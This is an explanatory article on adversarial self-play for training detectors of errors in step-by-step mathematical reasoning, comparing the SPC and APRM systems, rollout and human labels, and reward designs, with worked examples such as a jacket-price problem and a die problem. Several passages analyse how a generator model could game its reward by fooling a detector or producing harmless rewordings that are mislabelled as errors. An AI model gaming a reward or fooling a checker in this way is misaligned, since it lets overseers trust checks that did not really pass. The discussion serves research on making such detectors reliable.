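# Adversarial self-play for training detectors of reasoning errors in language models, and whether the detectors generalise

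## Error detectors for step-by-step reasoning and the shortage of labelled errors

Adversarial self-play is a way to train a language model to find mistakes in reasoning. One model, the *generator*, rewrites correct reasoning so that it contains an error. A second model, the *detector*, tries to find the error, and both models are trained on the result. Most of the work concerns mathematics. Training a detector requires many reasoning steps that someone has labelled right or wrong. These labels are scarce, and self-play is an attempt to produce more of them.

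### What a detector does

A language model solving a problem usually writes out its working, called its chain of reasoning or chain of thought, before answering. A *step* is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a line of working, that a reader can judge right or wrong given what comes before it. The *solver* is the model that wrote the solution.

Take a small problem. A jacket costs £80. A shop cuts the price by 25% and later raises the reduced price by 25%. What does the jacket cost now? A solver writes:

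1. A 25% cut takes £20 off the price, which leaves £60.
2. A 25% rise then adds £20.
3. £60 + £20 = £80, so the jacket costs £80 again.

The rise applies to £60, so it adds £15, and the right answer is £75. The error is in step 2. Step 3 adds correctly, and its result is wrong only because it uses the result of step 2, which is why people who label solutions often stop at the first wrong step. The mistake in step 2 is a *natural error*, meaning that the solver made it while trying to be right. A *planted error* is put into the reasoning on purpose by a generator or a person.

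The simplest checker compares only the final answer, £80, with the known answer and rejects the solution without locating the error. Where no answer key exists, an *outcome reward model* can be used instead. It is trained on many solutions labelled by whether their final answers are correct, and it gives a whole solution one score. A *process reward model* (PRM) gives each step a score or a right/wrong label, such as 0.97 for step 1 and 0.05 for step 2. A *critic* writes an analysis before its verdict. Here it might write that the second 25% applies to £60, not £80, so step 2 is wrong. "Detector" is the general word for all these learned checkers.

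Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the steps. If the solver had gone on to write 60 + 20 = 75, a second slip would have cancelled the first and the solution would have passed. Correct answers reached through wrong steps are common. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) hand-checked solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A substantial share contained wrong steps, and the share was larger for harder problems.

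Detectors can rank several solutions to one problem or reward a solver's sound steps during training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained an outcome model and a step-scoring model, and had each pick one solution out of 100 on recent science and mathematics exams. The step-scoring model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two models had learned from different training sets, the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using their large detector instead of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results than outcome labels.

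### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues had human labellers read solutions line by line and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. The labellers could see the final answer but no reference solution. To qualify, they had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers later mixed further test questions into the ordinary work and removed labellers whose quality had slipped. The 75% pass mark suggests how contestable a single step can be.

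The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of hard mathematics problems. Labelling was too expensive for the team to test its data collection choices at full scale, so it tested them on small models.

Labelling a solution with an obvious error provides little information, so Lightman and colleagues gave labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which their best current detector rated highly although the final answer was wrong. The detector had therefore missed something in each one. In the small-scale tests, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. The team also tried retraining the model that chose the solutions as labels came in, but this was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose and gave no improvement.

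Human labels also become outdated. Every solution in PRM800K came from a single solver built on GPT-4, and a newer solver may make different mistakes. Such a difference between the examples a detector trained on and those it meets in use is called a *distribution shift*. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this shift as one reason to seek another source of labels. They add that strong solvers make errors only an expert can identify, and that individual steps have no answer key, as final answers do.

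### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without the human labeller. They call a step good if it can still lead to the right answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and have a model finish the problem several times. Each completion is a *rollout*. If $a_j$ is the answer that rollout $j$ reaches, $a^*$ the known answer and $N$ the number of rollouts, the step can receive a soft label or a hard one:

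$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*) \qquad\qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\,\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

A step's soft label is the share of its rollouts that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight rollouts per step.

These labels measure whether a model can reach the right answer from a step, so they can misjudge whether the step itself is correct. In the jacket example, a capable solver that continues from step 2 may correct the rise to £15 and finish at £75. The hard label then marks step 2 correct despite its error. A weak solver may fail in all eight continuations from step 1, and the label then marks a correct step wrong.

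Estimates of how often these labels are wrong vary. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that hard labels from four rollouts agreed with theirs 86% of the time. More rollouts lowered the agreement, because each extra attempt is another chance to recover from a wrong step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with seven solvers and found 61% to 67% agreement with the human labels in PRM800K. PRM800K has harder problems and is heavily skewed towards wrong solutions, which probably explains part of the gap.

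A bigger solver does not reliably improve the labels either. It helped on the grade-school problems, but in the tests by Xie and colleagues, a general-purpose solver with 14 billion parameters produced labels that were 61.0% accurate, compared with 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. The accuracy of the larger solver's labels rose to about 68% when they had another model discard the rollouts that openly corrected the step in question.

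Labelling steps with rollouts is cheaper than using experts but still takes a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that one run took roughly 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors to label about a million steps with eight rollouts each, or some 83 seconds of processor time per label.

To compare the sources of labels, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on rollout labels, on labels from a large language model prompted to judge each step, and on PRM800K. They tested the detectors on ProcessBench and Best-of-8. In ProcessBench, a detector must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge the whole solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. In Best-of-8, the detector picks one of eight solutions, and the score is how often the chosen solution's final answer is right.

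| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Whether human or automatic labels do better depends on the test. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that their automatic labels beat the human-labelled PRM800K on MATH, which they attributed to distribution shift and the smaller size of the human dataset. They were measuring how well a detector picks solutions, and on that measure Zhang and colleagues also found their rollout labels ahead, by one point. At locating errors, human labels won by 16 points with less than a third of the data. So PRM800K was still more useful than the argument from distribution shift suggests, at least for finding errors in mathematics, but there was too little data of that quality.

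Cleaning the data helps a good deal. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the 860,000. A 7-billion-parameter detector trained on 1.5 million samples filtered in this way reached 73.5 on ProcessBench. A fair test of self-play would compare it with fixed data filtered like this, which is a much stronger baseline than raw rollouts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a recent alternative that takes the labels for step verifiers from formal verification tools.

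### Where the idea of a game comes from

The proposal to generate errors through a game draws on two older lines of research and two standard ways of training a model. *Fine-tuning on examples* trains an existing model further on inputs paired with the outputs its developers want. The model learns to imitate those outputs, so someone has to supply them. *Reinforcement learning* needs only a score, or reward, for each of the model's attempts, and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

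In *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the opposition gets stronger as the learner does. An early example is Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), which described a program that learned to beat the person who wrote it in eight or ten hours of play. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began from databases of recorded games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games. Its program, AlphaZero, started from random moves and the rules alone, and within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. Nobody had to label positions, because the rules scored the end of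 each game as a win, a loss or a draw.

*Adversarial training* sets a model against an opponent whose purpose is to make it fail. The best-known version is the generative adversarial network of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into, for instance, an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image $x$ is real. Both work on one quantity, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ to lower:

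$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator and discriminator to counterfeiters and police. They note that an earlier method, which trained a learner to tell real data from a fixed source of noise, slowed dramatically once the learner had a roughly correct picture of even part of the data. An opponent that adapts avoids this slowdown, but a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator can collapse into producing a few outputs over and over.

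The analogy with error detection fails in two ways. First, training a generative adversarial network ends, in theory, with perfect forgeries and a discriminator that can only guess, $D = 1/2$ everywhere. That is fine when the goal is to generate images, but here the goal is the detector, and it still has errors to find because a wrong step stays wrong however plausible it looks. Second, the labels can be wrong. The rules of chess determine the result of a game, and an image is a forgery if the generator made it, but a generator that tries to spoil a step may leave it correct by accident. The method therefore needs a *label check*, a procedure that decides, without the detector, whether a planted error really is an error.

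### The proposal

The full scheme trains a generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the detector passes as correct. It discards any that fail the label check and trains the detector on the rest, mixed with correct steps. This cycle, called a *round*, then repeats. Lightman and colleagues could only select hard errors from those their solver happened to make, whereas a generator can be trained to produce them. The generator loses when the detector catches an error, so it has to look for others. If it improves as the detector improves, it would supply an unlimited number of labelled errors, always near the limit of what the detector can catch. Chen and colleagues built one such system, SPC (Self-Play Critic), and Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) built another, APRM, in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*.

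Does adversarial self-play produce a better detector than training on fixed data, including carefully cleaned fixed data? Does the gain hold for errors the generator did not write? A detector trained against a single generator could become very good at catching that generator's errors, but in use it has to catch naturally occurring ones.

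## Training a generator to write errors that are hard to spot

SPC's generator receives a problem, the solution so far and one correct step, and returns a wrong version of that step. It starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate examples of correct steps changed into wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then makes its errors more damaging to a solver and harder for the detector to catch.

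### Imitating errors that a solver really made

The examples come from PRM800K, which often contains several continuations of the same partial solution. Chen and colleagues could therefore extract pairs of steps that follow the same working, one that human labellers marked right and one that they marked wrong. The wrong step in each pair is a natural error. Because Lightman and colleagues favoured "convincing" wrong solutions, one detector had presumably already missed some of these errors.

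Each pair contains a correct step and a wrong one, but not the reasoning for turning the first into the second, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write that reasoning. They gave it both steps and asked it to explain the correct one, choose one of five error types, describe in detail how to introduce the error, and finish with the wrong step. GPT-4 also had to write as if it had not seen the wrong step in advance, because the generator would have to invent its own errors.

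The table below lists the five types with cases from the prompt. The last column applies each type to the jacket problem, where the correct second step is "25% of £60 is £15, so the price rises to £75".

| Error type | Cases listed in the prompt | The jacket step with such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error | Systematic miscounting; an incomplete list of factors; a figure drawn the wrong way round | A cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel, so the price is £80 |
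| Calculation error | Wrong simplification or factorisation; a substitution error | 25% of £60 is £12, so the price is £72 |
| Misunderstanding the conditions | Using only part of a condition; misreading what the problem asks | The rise is 25% of the original £80, so the price is £80 |
| Incorrect rule, formula or property | Misidentified primes; misapplied properties of complex numbers | To raise a price by 25%, divide it by 0.75, so the price is £80 |
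| Incorrect approach | An incomplete solution | The new price is the average of £80 and £60, which is £70 |

The error types overlap. Someone who adds £20 to the reduced price may have misread the problem or reasoned badly about percentages, and the written step can look the same either way. The list is more useful for getting a model to produce varied errors than for classifying errors.

This procedure produced about 13,000 examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on them for three passes, using the same prompt without the reference wrong step. The generator learned to analyse the step, name an error type and plan the change before writing the altered step. The detector sees only the altered step and the working before it.

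### Rewarding errors that do damage and pass

After fine-tuning, the generator could write errors, but only 21.5% of its attacks on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solver succeeded. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the solver usually reached the right answer from the original step and never did from the altered one.

For the reinforcement learning stage, three solvers with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters (one Llama model and two Qwen models) answered problems from PRM800K's training set. Chen and colleagues discarded problems that a solver failed in all four attempts. They drew about 90% of the data from problems that the solver got right once or twice, because it had little left to learn from easier ones. From each correct solution, they picked one step at random for the generator to rewrite with an error.

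Every altered step has one of three outcomes. It may do no harm to the solver, it may do harm and be caught by the detector, or it may do harm and pass. Only the last earns the generator a reward of +1, and the other two earn −1. Each round used 2,000 examples of each outcome. Training then raised or lowered the probability of an output according to its *advantage*, which is roughly how much better it did than average:

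$$A = R - b - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward over the data. The last term, with $\beta = 0.1$, is a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its starting version. If the data is split equally among the three outcomes, $b = (1 - 1 - 1)/3 = -1/3$. Before the penalty, an error that does harm and passes has an advantage of $+4/3$, and each failure has an advantage of $-2/3$.

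The equal split makes a large difference because successful attempts are rare. The detector at first missed about a fifth of the harmful errors, so only about 4% of all attempts both misled the solver and went undetected. A random sample of attempts would have trained the generator mostly on failures.

The harm requirement may look unnecessary when the aim is to fool a detector. Suppose the generator earned +1 whenever the detector passed its step and −1 otherwise. Let $v$ be the probability that the altered step is really wrong, $c$ the share of right steps that the detector passes, and $w$ the share of wrong steps that it passes. The chance that the altered step passes is

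$$v\,w + (1-v)\,c \;=\; c - v\,(c-w)$$

Any useful detector passes right steps more often than wrong ones, so $c$ exceeds $w$ and the chance of passing is highest when $v = 0$. The generator therefore does best by making no errors. For example, it could reword "25% of £60 is £15" as "a quarter of £60 comes to £15" and be rewarded.

SPC's own detector gives a rough measure of this incentive. Before self-play, it passed 67.8% of right steps and 25.8% of wrong ones in a test on PRM800K. At those rates, a harmless rewording would receive an average reward of $0.678 - 0.322 = +0.36$, while a typical error would receive $0.258 - 0.742 = -0.48$. A better detector widens this gap, so the game would break down faster as the detector improved.

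With the full reward, the share of successful attacks rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds. When Chen and colleagues left the solver's outcome out of the reward, it fell from 21.5% to 12.1% after one round. The detector passed 19.6% of this generator's harmful errors, so they were no better hidden than before any reinforcement learning, when it passed 20.6%. Multiplying the two rates shows that the share of all attempts that do harm and pass the detector fell from about 4.4% to 2.4%. It was about 10% for the generator trained for two rounds with the full reward.

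The test that produced the 12.1% was milder than the scheme in the formula. Chen and colleagues left harmless steps out of the data rather than rewarding them, so the generator learned only from harmful errors that the detector had caught or passed. A likely explanation for the collapse is that the errors that pass look most like correct steps. Training the generator to produce them also makes it produce more correct steps, and without harmless steps in the data as negative examples, nothing counters this. All of these success rates come from a single 7-billion-parameter solver, but the drop below the starting point is hard to explain by a lack of training.

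The generator's reward can also depend only on whether the solver gets the right answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) trains a solver to recover from corrupted working, without a detector. The same model, given a different prompt, acts as a "polluter" that rewrites a passage making up about a tenth of a correct solution. The polluter's reward is 1 if the solver then gets the wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Training uses only problems that the model initially solves in all four attempts, so a failure probably comes from the corruption.

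This reward gives the polluter no reason to hide the error, and a solver can be surprisingly easy to mislead. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 corrupt solutions to grade-school problems that four untrained solvers had each answered correctly in all four attempts. The solvers' accuracy fell to between 12% and 15%. A solver tends to continue from the text it is given without checking it, so its failure shows that an error did damage but reveals little about how visible the error was. SPC therefore needs the detector's verdict as well.

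### APRM's reward for a caught error

The generator in APRM starts from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and alters *gold steps*, Juneja and colleagues' term for steps from the reference solutions in the training part of MATH. It has no human-labelled wrong steps to copy, so it learns from reward alone, through proximal policy optimisation, a standard form of reinforcement learning that limits the size of each update. SPC's generator begins by imitating natural errors and then alters steps that solvers wrote.

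A symbolic label check, which compares the altered step with the gold one, decides whether the step is wrong. The rewards differ from SPC's in one place:

| What happens to the altered step | SPC | APRM |
|---|---|---|
| It passes the label check as an error, and the detector misses it | +1 | +1 |
| It passes the label check as an error, and the detector catches it | −1 | 0 |
| It fails the label check | −1 | −1 |

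This changes which errors are worth attempting. With $v$ now standing for the probability that a step passes the label check as an error, the average rewards are

$$\text{SPC: } 2vw - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{APRM: } v(1+w) - 1$$

SPC's reward can favour subtle errors where APRM's favours blatant ones. In a hypothetical example, one generator writes blatant errors and another makes subtle changes. The first generator's attempts are wrong 95% of the time, and the detector misses 10% of those errors. The second's are wrong half the time, and the detector misses half of those errors. SPC's reward averages −0.81 for the first generator and −0.50 for the second, while APRM's averages +0.05 and −0.25.

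SPC's reward is no higher for a caught error than for a harmless step, so a generator loses nothing by risking a change so slight that it may not be an error. APRM's reward encourages the generator to be reliably wrong first, and most of the remaining gain comes from fooling the detector only when nearly all the generator's steps are wrong. This suits a generator that has not practised on examples of errors, since it can make progress before it fools the detector. The formulas describe only the rewards, and SPC's equal thirds also change how much each outcome counts in training.

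The two systems also differ in how they reward errors that don't change the final answer. SPC gives its generator −1 for a wrong step if the solver recovers from it, so the generator learns to avoid mistakes that a solver readily repairs. APRM can reward such a step because its label check covers only the step, not the answer that follows.

A generator that finds one trick that works may repeat it endlessly, as generators in generative adversarial networks can. To discourage this, Juneja and colleagues add two terms to the average reward $U_G$:

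$$U'_G = U_G - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}) + c_H\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first is a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_{\theta_0}$, and the second is a bonus for *entropy*, $H$, which is larger when the generator spreads its probability over many outputs. Both weights are 0.01. Juneja and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of this kind, every possible output keeps some probability at the optimum, and conclude that the generator cannot end up producing only a few errors.

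The proof gives little practical protection at these settings. At the optimum with both terms, an advantage of one point in reward multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{1/0.02} = e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so an output can have a non-zero probability and still never appear. The entropy bonus does seem to help in practice. When Juneja and colleagues removed it, the average accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter solver guided by the resulting detector fell from 85.2% to 80.9% across three sets of problems. They do not report how varied the generator's errors were, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

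A more capable generator may also produce a wider range of errors. Juneja and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B in each role, and solvers gained more from using the larger model as the generator than as the detector. Using it in both roles raised average accuracy by about 3.8 points. Llama-2-13B is from an older generation, so the two models differed in more than size.

Juneja and colleagues also suspect that the detector misses some errors about the conditions of a theorem because it gets little practice on them. They think the generator struggles to write such errors, possibly because an 8-billion-parameter model is too small. In one solution that the detector passed, a solver tried to prove an inequality for positive $a$, $b$ and $c$ with a sum of 3 by applying Jensen's inequality to $f(x) = x/(1+x^2)$. Jensen's inequality requires the function to be concave over the whole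 range in use, but $f$ is concave only up to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and one of the three numbers could be nearly 3. The solver's conclusion is true anyway, because $f$ never exceeds $1/2$. The detector also missed an error of this kind involving a convergence test for series.

### One problem at three points in training

Juneja and colleagues illustrate the generator's progress with a problem about a die whose faces show 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, every odd number on the die doubles, and if it is even, every even number halves. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll.

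Two of the six faces are odd, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3. The faces then become 2, 2, 6, 4, 6 and 8, and the chance of a 2 is 2/6. The first roll is even with probability 2/3. The faces then become 1, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and the chance of a 2 is 1/6. The answer weights each case by how likely it is:

$$\frac13\cdot\frac26 + \frac23\cdot\frac16 = \frac19 + \frac19 = \frac29$$

At training step 500 the generator miscounts. It writes that there are three odd numbers and three even ones, although it goes on to list two odd numbers and four even ones, and it gives each case a probability of 1/2. If the rest of the solution is correct, the result is

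$$\frac12\cdot\frac26 + \frac12\cdot\frac16 = \frac14$$

By training step 1,000, the generator misreads the problem, writing that an odd first roll doubles *all* the numbers, which gives faces of 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16. The doubling is correct, so a reader would have to go back to the question to see that the step is wrong. The new die has one 2, so both cases have a 1/6 chance and the final answer would be 1/6.

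At training step 3,000 it gets both versions of the die right, states the correct probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for the first roll, and then ignores them. It takes a plain average of the two cases:

$$\frac{2/6 + 1/6}{2} = \frac14$$

All the arithmetic is correct, but the method is wrong. A plain average gives each case a weight of 1/2, as the miscount at training step 500 did, so both errors lead to the same wrong answer. A reader can find the miscount by counting the numbers in the sentence, but has to know that the cases need weighting to find the later error.

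The progression fits a reward that first makes the generator reliably wrong and then makes its errors harder to catch. But it is one example, chosen by the developers, and the three outputs do not seem to alter the same step. The correct step printed beside them only counts the odd and even faces, while the output from training step 3,000 solves the whole problem and is about 1.8 times as long. If that output were an edit of the printed step, at least 44% of its characters would be new. The label check rejects edits above 35%, so the output probably replaced a later gold step. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from altering a part of the solution where there was more to get wrong.

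### What "subtle" means

SPC's generator is prompted to write a wrong step that is "subtle enough to be easily overlooked", but the prompt doesn't specify by whom. In the reward, an error counts as subtle if the current detector misses it, so the same error can stop being subtle when the detector is updated. After one round of training, SPC's generator got 32.5% of its valid errors past the original detector but only 13.2% past the updated one. Lightman and colleagues' "convincing" solutions were also convincing in this limited sense, to one detector at one time.

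"Subtle" can also mean that the edit is small. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a model introduce errors into its own correct solutions by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per step. They discarded any altered step that differed too much from the original. Their five error types are narrower than SPC's and stay within a single calculation: wrong arithmetic, a wrong substitution, a missing term, a wrong order of operations and a wrong symbol. Slips within a step made up about 75% of the errors they found in a 7-billion-parameter solver's work, which is a good reason to train on them.

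They used the altered steps to train the solver to prefer the correct versions, without a detector, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 52.2% to 59.9%. The training also included the solver's ordinary wrong solutions. The result suggests that small edits make useful training examples, but not that they are hard to spot. Changing "leaves £60" to "leaves £600" in the jacket problem adds only one character, yet most readers would notice it at once. APRM limits the size of its edits but doesn't reward smaller edits within that limit.

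A third sense of "hard to spot" is hard for any reader to spot. Neither system measures this, and readers differ too much for one detector to represent them all. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared human contractors with two language models at finding bugs inserted into code. Both models caught many more bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge the code required, so more qualified programmers might have caught more. Still, a bug that was hard for these contractors was often easy for a model, and the reverse can presumably happen too.

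A planted error may get past the detector because it is a deep mistake, or because its wording happens to exploit a weakness that people don't share. Both systems give the generator +1 in either case. Their rewards also don't depend on whether a solver would ever make the mistake, so a generator can drift towards errors that are merely strange.

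## Checking that a planted error really is an error

A planted error needs a label before either model can train on it. Neither model can supply the label, because the generator is rewarded only when its step counts as an error, and the detector's judgement is what the training is meant to improve. If a harmless rewording is labelled "wrong", the detector loses a point for accepting it and learns to reject sound steps, while a real error labelled "right" teaches the detector to accept that error.

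A few bad labels can also grow into many. Suppose that 5% of the steps that a label check calls wrong are really sound. With the pass rates of SPC's detector before self-play (67.8% for right steps and 25.8% for wrong ones), sound steps make up this share of the supposed errors that get past it:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.678}{0.05 \times 0.678 + 0.95 \times 0.258} \approx 0.12$$

About one in eight of the generator's apparent successes would then be sound steps. The generator receives +1 for each of them, so it learns to produce more, and their share grows as the detector improves. The label check therefore has to work even when the generator is rewarded for producing sound steps that the check mislabels as errors.

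Chen and colleagues ruled out human labelling as too laborious and a language-model judge as biased. They use the solver instead.

### SPC's rollout test

The test starts from a solution that reached the right answer. The generator alters one step. The solver that wrote the solution then finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. In the jacket problem, a solver that continues from "25% of £60 is £15, so the price rises to £75" will nearly always answer £75. If the generator changes this to "25% of £60 is £12, so the price rises to £72" and the solver never gets back to £75, the altered step counts as an error.

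The rollouts from the original step act as a control. On a hard problem, a solver often fails wherever it starts, so failure after an altered step is weak evidence that the alteration is an error unless the same solver usually succeeds from the original step.

Let $q$ be the solver's true success rate from the altered step and $N$ the number of rollouts. The altered step counts as an error if all $N$ rollouts fail, which happens with probability $(1-q)^N$. The table gives this probability for two illustrative values, $N=4$ and $N=8$, assuming the original step has passed its half of the test.

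| Solver's true success rate from the altered step | Counts as an error, 4 rollouts | Counts as an error, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% | 43.0% |
| 25% | 31.6% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The same formula applies to sound and wrong steps, because the test measures only how often the solver reaches the answer. If the solver succeeds half the time from a harmless rewording, all four rollouts fail 6.25% of the time, which makes the rewording look like an error. But the test also requires at least three of four rollouts from the original step to succeed. The original should have the same 50% success rate, so this happens only 31% of the time. About 2% of such rewordings therefore meet both conditions and are mislabelled as errors. The figure is at most about 2.3% for any other success rate, so chance alone produces few false errors.

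The test discards real errors much more often than it mislabels rewordings. If the solver repairs an error a quarter of the time, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four rollouts succeeds and the test discards the error. Doubling the rollouts to eight cuts the mislabelled rewordings in the table from 6.25% to 0.4% but raises the discarded errors from 68% to 90%, which narrows the range of errors that remain.

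SPC's training data therefore under-represents recoverable errors, so the detector gets less practice at flagging them, though discarding them doesn't teach it to accept them. It should still flag these errors because another solver might not recover from them.

The steps labelled "right" can also be mislabelled, because Chen and colleagues take them from solutions with correct final answers, which can still contain wrong steps. If the solver repairs such a step in at least 75% of its rollouts, the step can pass the test as an original step.

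Extra rollouts also can't remove one kind of false error. The generator might replace a step with a sound first step of a method that the solver can't complete. The solver then fails on every rollout, so the test labels the step an error. A detector will usually pass such a step because it is sound, so the generator is rewarded for producing more of them. Chen and colleagues don't report checking the labels by hand, which would have shown how common these steps are.

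### Correctness and the chance of success

Rollout labels measure a solver's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether a step is correct. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts this chance a *value model*, and a detector trained on rollout labels partly becomes one.

The difference matters most for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench contains 521 of them among its 3,400 cases, nearly all from its harder problems. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on Wang and colleagues' rollout labels, and it located the error in 3.8% of these cases on average across four sets of problems. The figure was 38.2% for a detector trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and 53.9% for Zhang and colleagues' own detector, trained on labels that rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on. Ordinary rollout labels mark a repaired error as right, whereas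 SPC leaves it out, so SPC's detector should be harmed less. Still, the results show that a detector is likely to miss these errors when its training data rarely marks them as wrong.

Research on rollout labels also helps to judge SPC's two thresholds. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of successful rollouts that a step needed to count as right. The detectors got worse as the required share rose, and the best rule was to call a step wrong only if every rollout failed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns detectors for problems that include images, seems to conflict with this result. It reports that labels are least reliable for steps labelled right because of very few successful rollouts.

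Both findings can be true, because steps with one or two successes in eight are probably a mixture of sound steps on hard problems and wrong steps that the solver sometimes repairs. Labelling them all wrong does more harm than labelling them all right, but either choice probably mislabels some of them. SPC avoids these ambiguous steps by requiring that every attempt from the altered step fail and at least 75% of attempts from the original step succeed.

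The accuracy of rollout labels also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared rollout labels from four models with the human labels in ProcessBench, using eight rollouts per step. They also measured how often each model solved each problem in 16 attempts. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from problems that the model rarely solved. A capable mathematics model also placed many errors too late, mostly on problems that it usually solved, because it could correct the first mistake and failed only after later mistakes had accumulated.

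SPC mostly uses problems that a solver often gets wrong, and on these a failed rollout is weaker evidence that the step is wrong. The control rollouts correct for much of this. Ding and colleagues make a similar correction by dividing a step's success rate by the solver's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If the solver succeeds in only 30% of attempts from scratch, a step from which 30% of rollouts succeed therefore scores 1. Combined with softer labels for the steps just before the apparent error and stricter selection of examples, this correction raised their detector's ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. SPC is less prone to labels that place the error too late, because the step the generator changed is already known.

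Xie and colleagues clean their labels by not counting a rollout in a step's favour if it openly corrects that step. With this one change to the labels on 128,000 solutions, the resulting detector's ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3. SPC could treat rollouts from an altered step in the same way, so that an error the solver noticed and fixed would still count as an error. This would require a language model to recognise the corrections, although spotting an open correction is a narrower job than judging a step.

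Their other improvement lets the detector's score overrule a label when the two differ sharply, and it raised F1 further, to 57.4. It would not suit self-play. With fixed data, a sharp difference often means that the label is wrong. In self-play, it can also mean that the generator has fooled the detector, so the procedure would relabel the most useful planted errors as correct.

### APRM's comparison with a gold step

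APRM's label check, which Juneja and colleagues call an oracle, first applies four filters to make sure that the altered step and the gold step are close but not identical. It then applies seven checks to determine whether the altered step is wrong. It uses neither rollouts nor a language model.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| *Filters* | |
| Length | Between half and twice the length of the gold step |
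| Similarity | Between 0.5 and 0.9, from a model that turns sentences into vectors and compares their directions |
| Copying | The text is not identical |
| Amount of editing | At most 0.35, from the number of single-character edits scaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| *Evidence of an error* | |
| Symbolic comparison | The expressions still differ after simplification |
| Numerical comparison | The values differ by more than $10^{-6}$ at some test point |
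| Legality | The step contains an illegal operation, such as division by zero |
| Preconditions | The step uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold |
| Units | The units or dimensions don't match |
| Shared content | The names, numbers and operators overlap by 50% to 95% |
| Variables | The symbols have roles that conflict with those in the gold step |

This design keeps errors that a solver would repair and avoids running rollouts, but it needs a written solution to every problem.

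As Juneja and colleagues print the rule that combines the checks, however, a step counts as incorrect only if all seven checks in the lower half of the table come out positive. The step would have to differ from the gold step in value and also contain an illegal operation, a misapplied theorem and confused units. Their own example of an early planted error, the miscount of odd and even faces on the die, involves no theorem, units or illegal operation. The rule would therefore count it as correct and deduct a point from the generator, as it would for almost any arithmetic slip. The symbolic and numerical comparisons can also abstain when a step contains nothing suitable to compare, and the rule assigns no value to an abstention.

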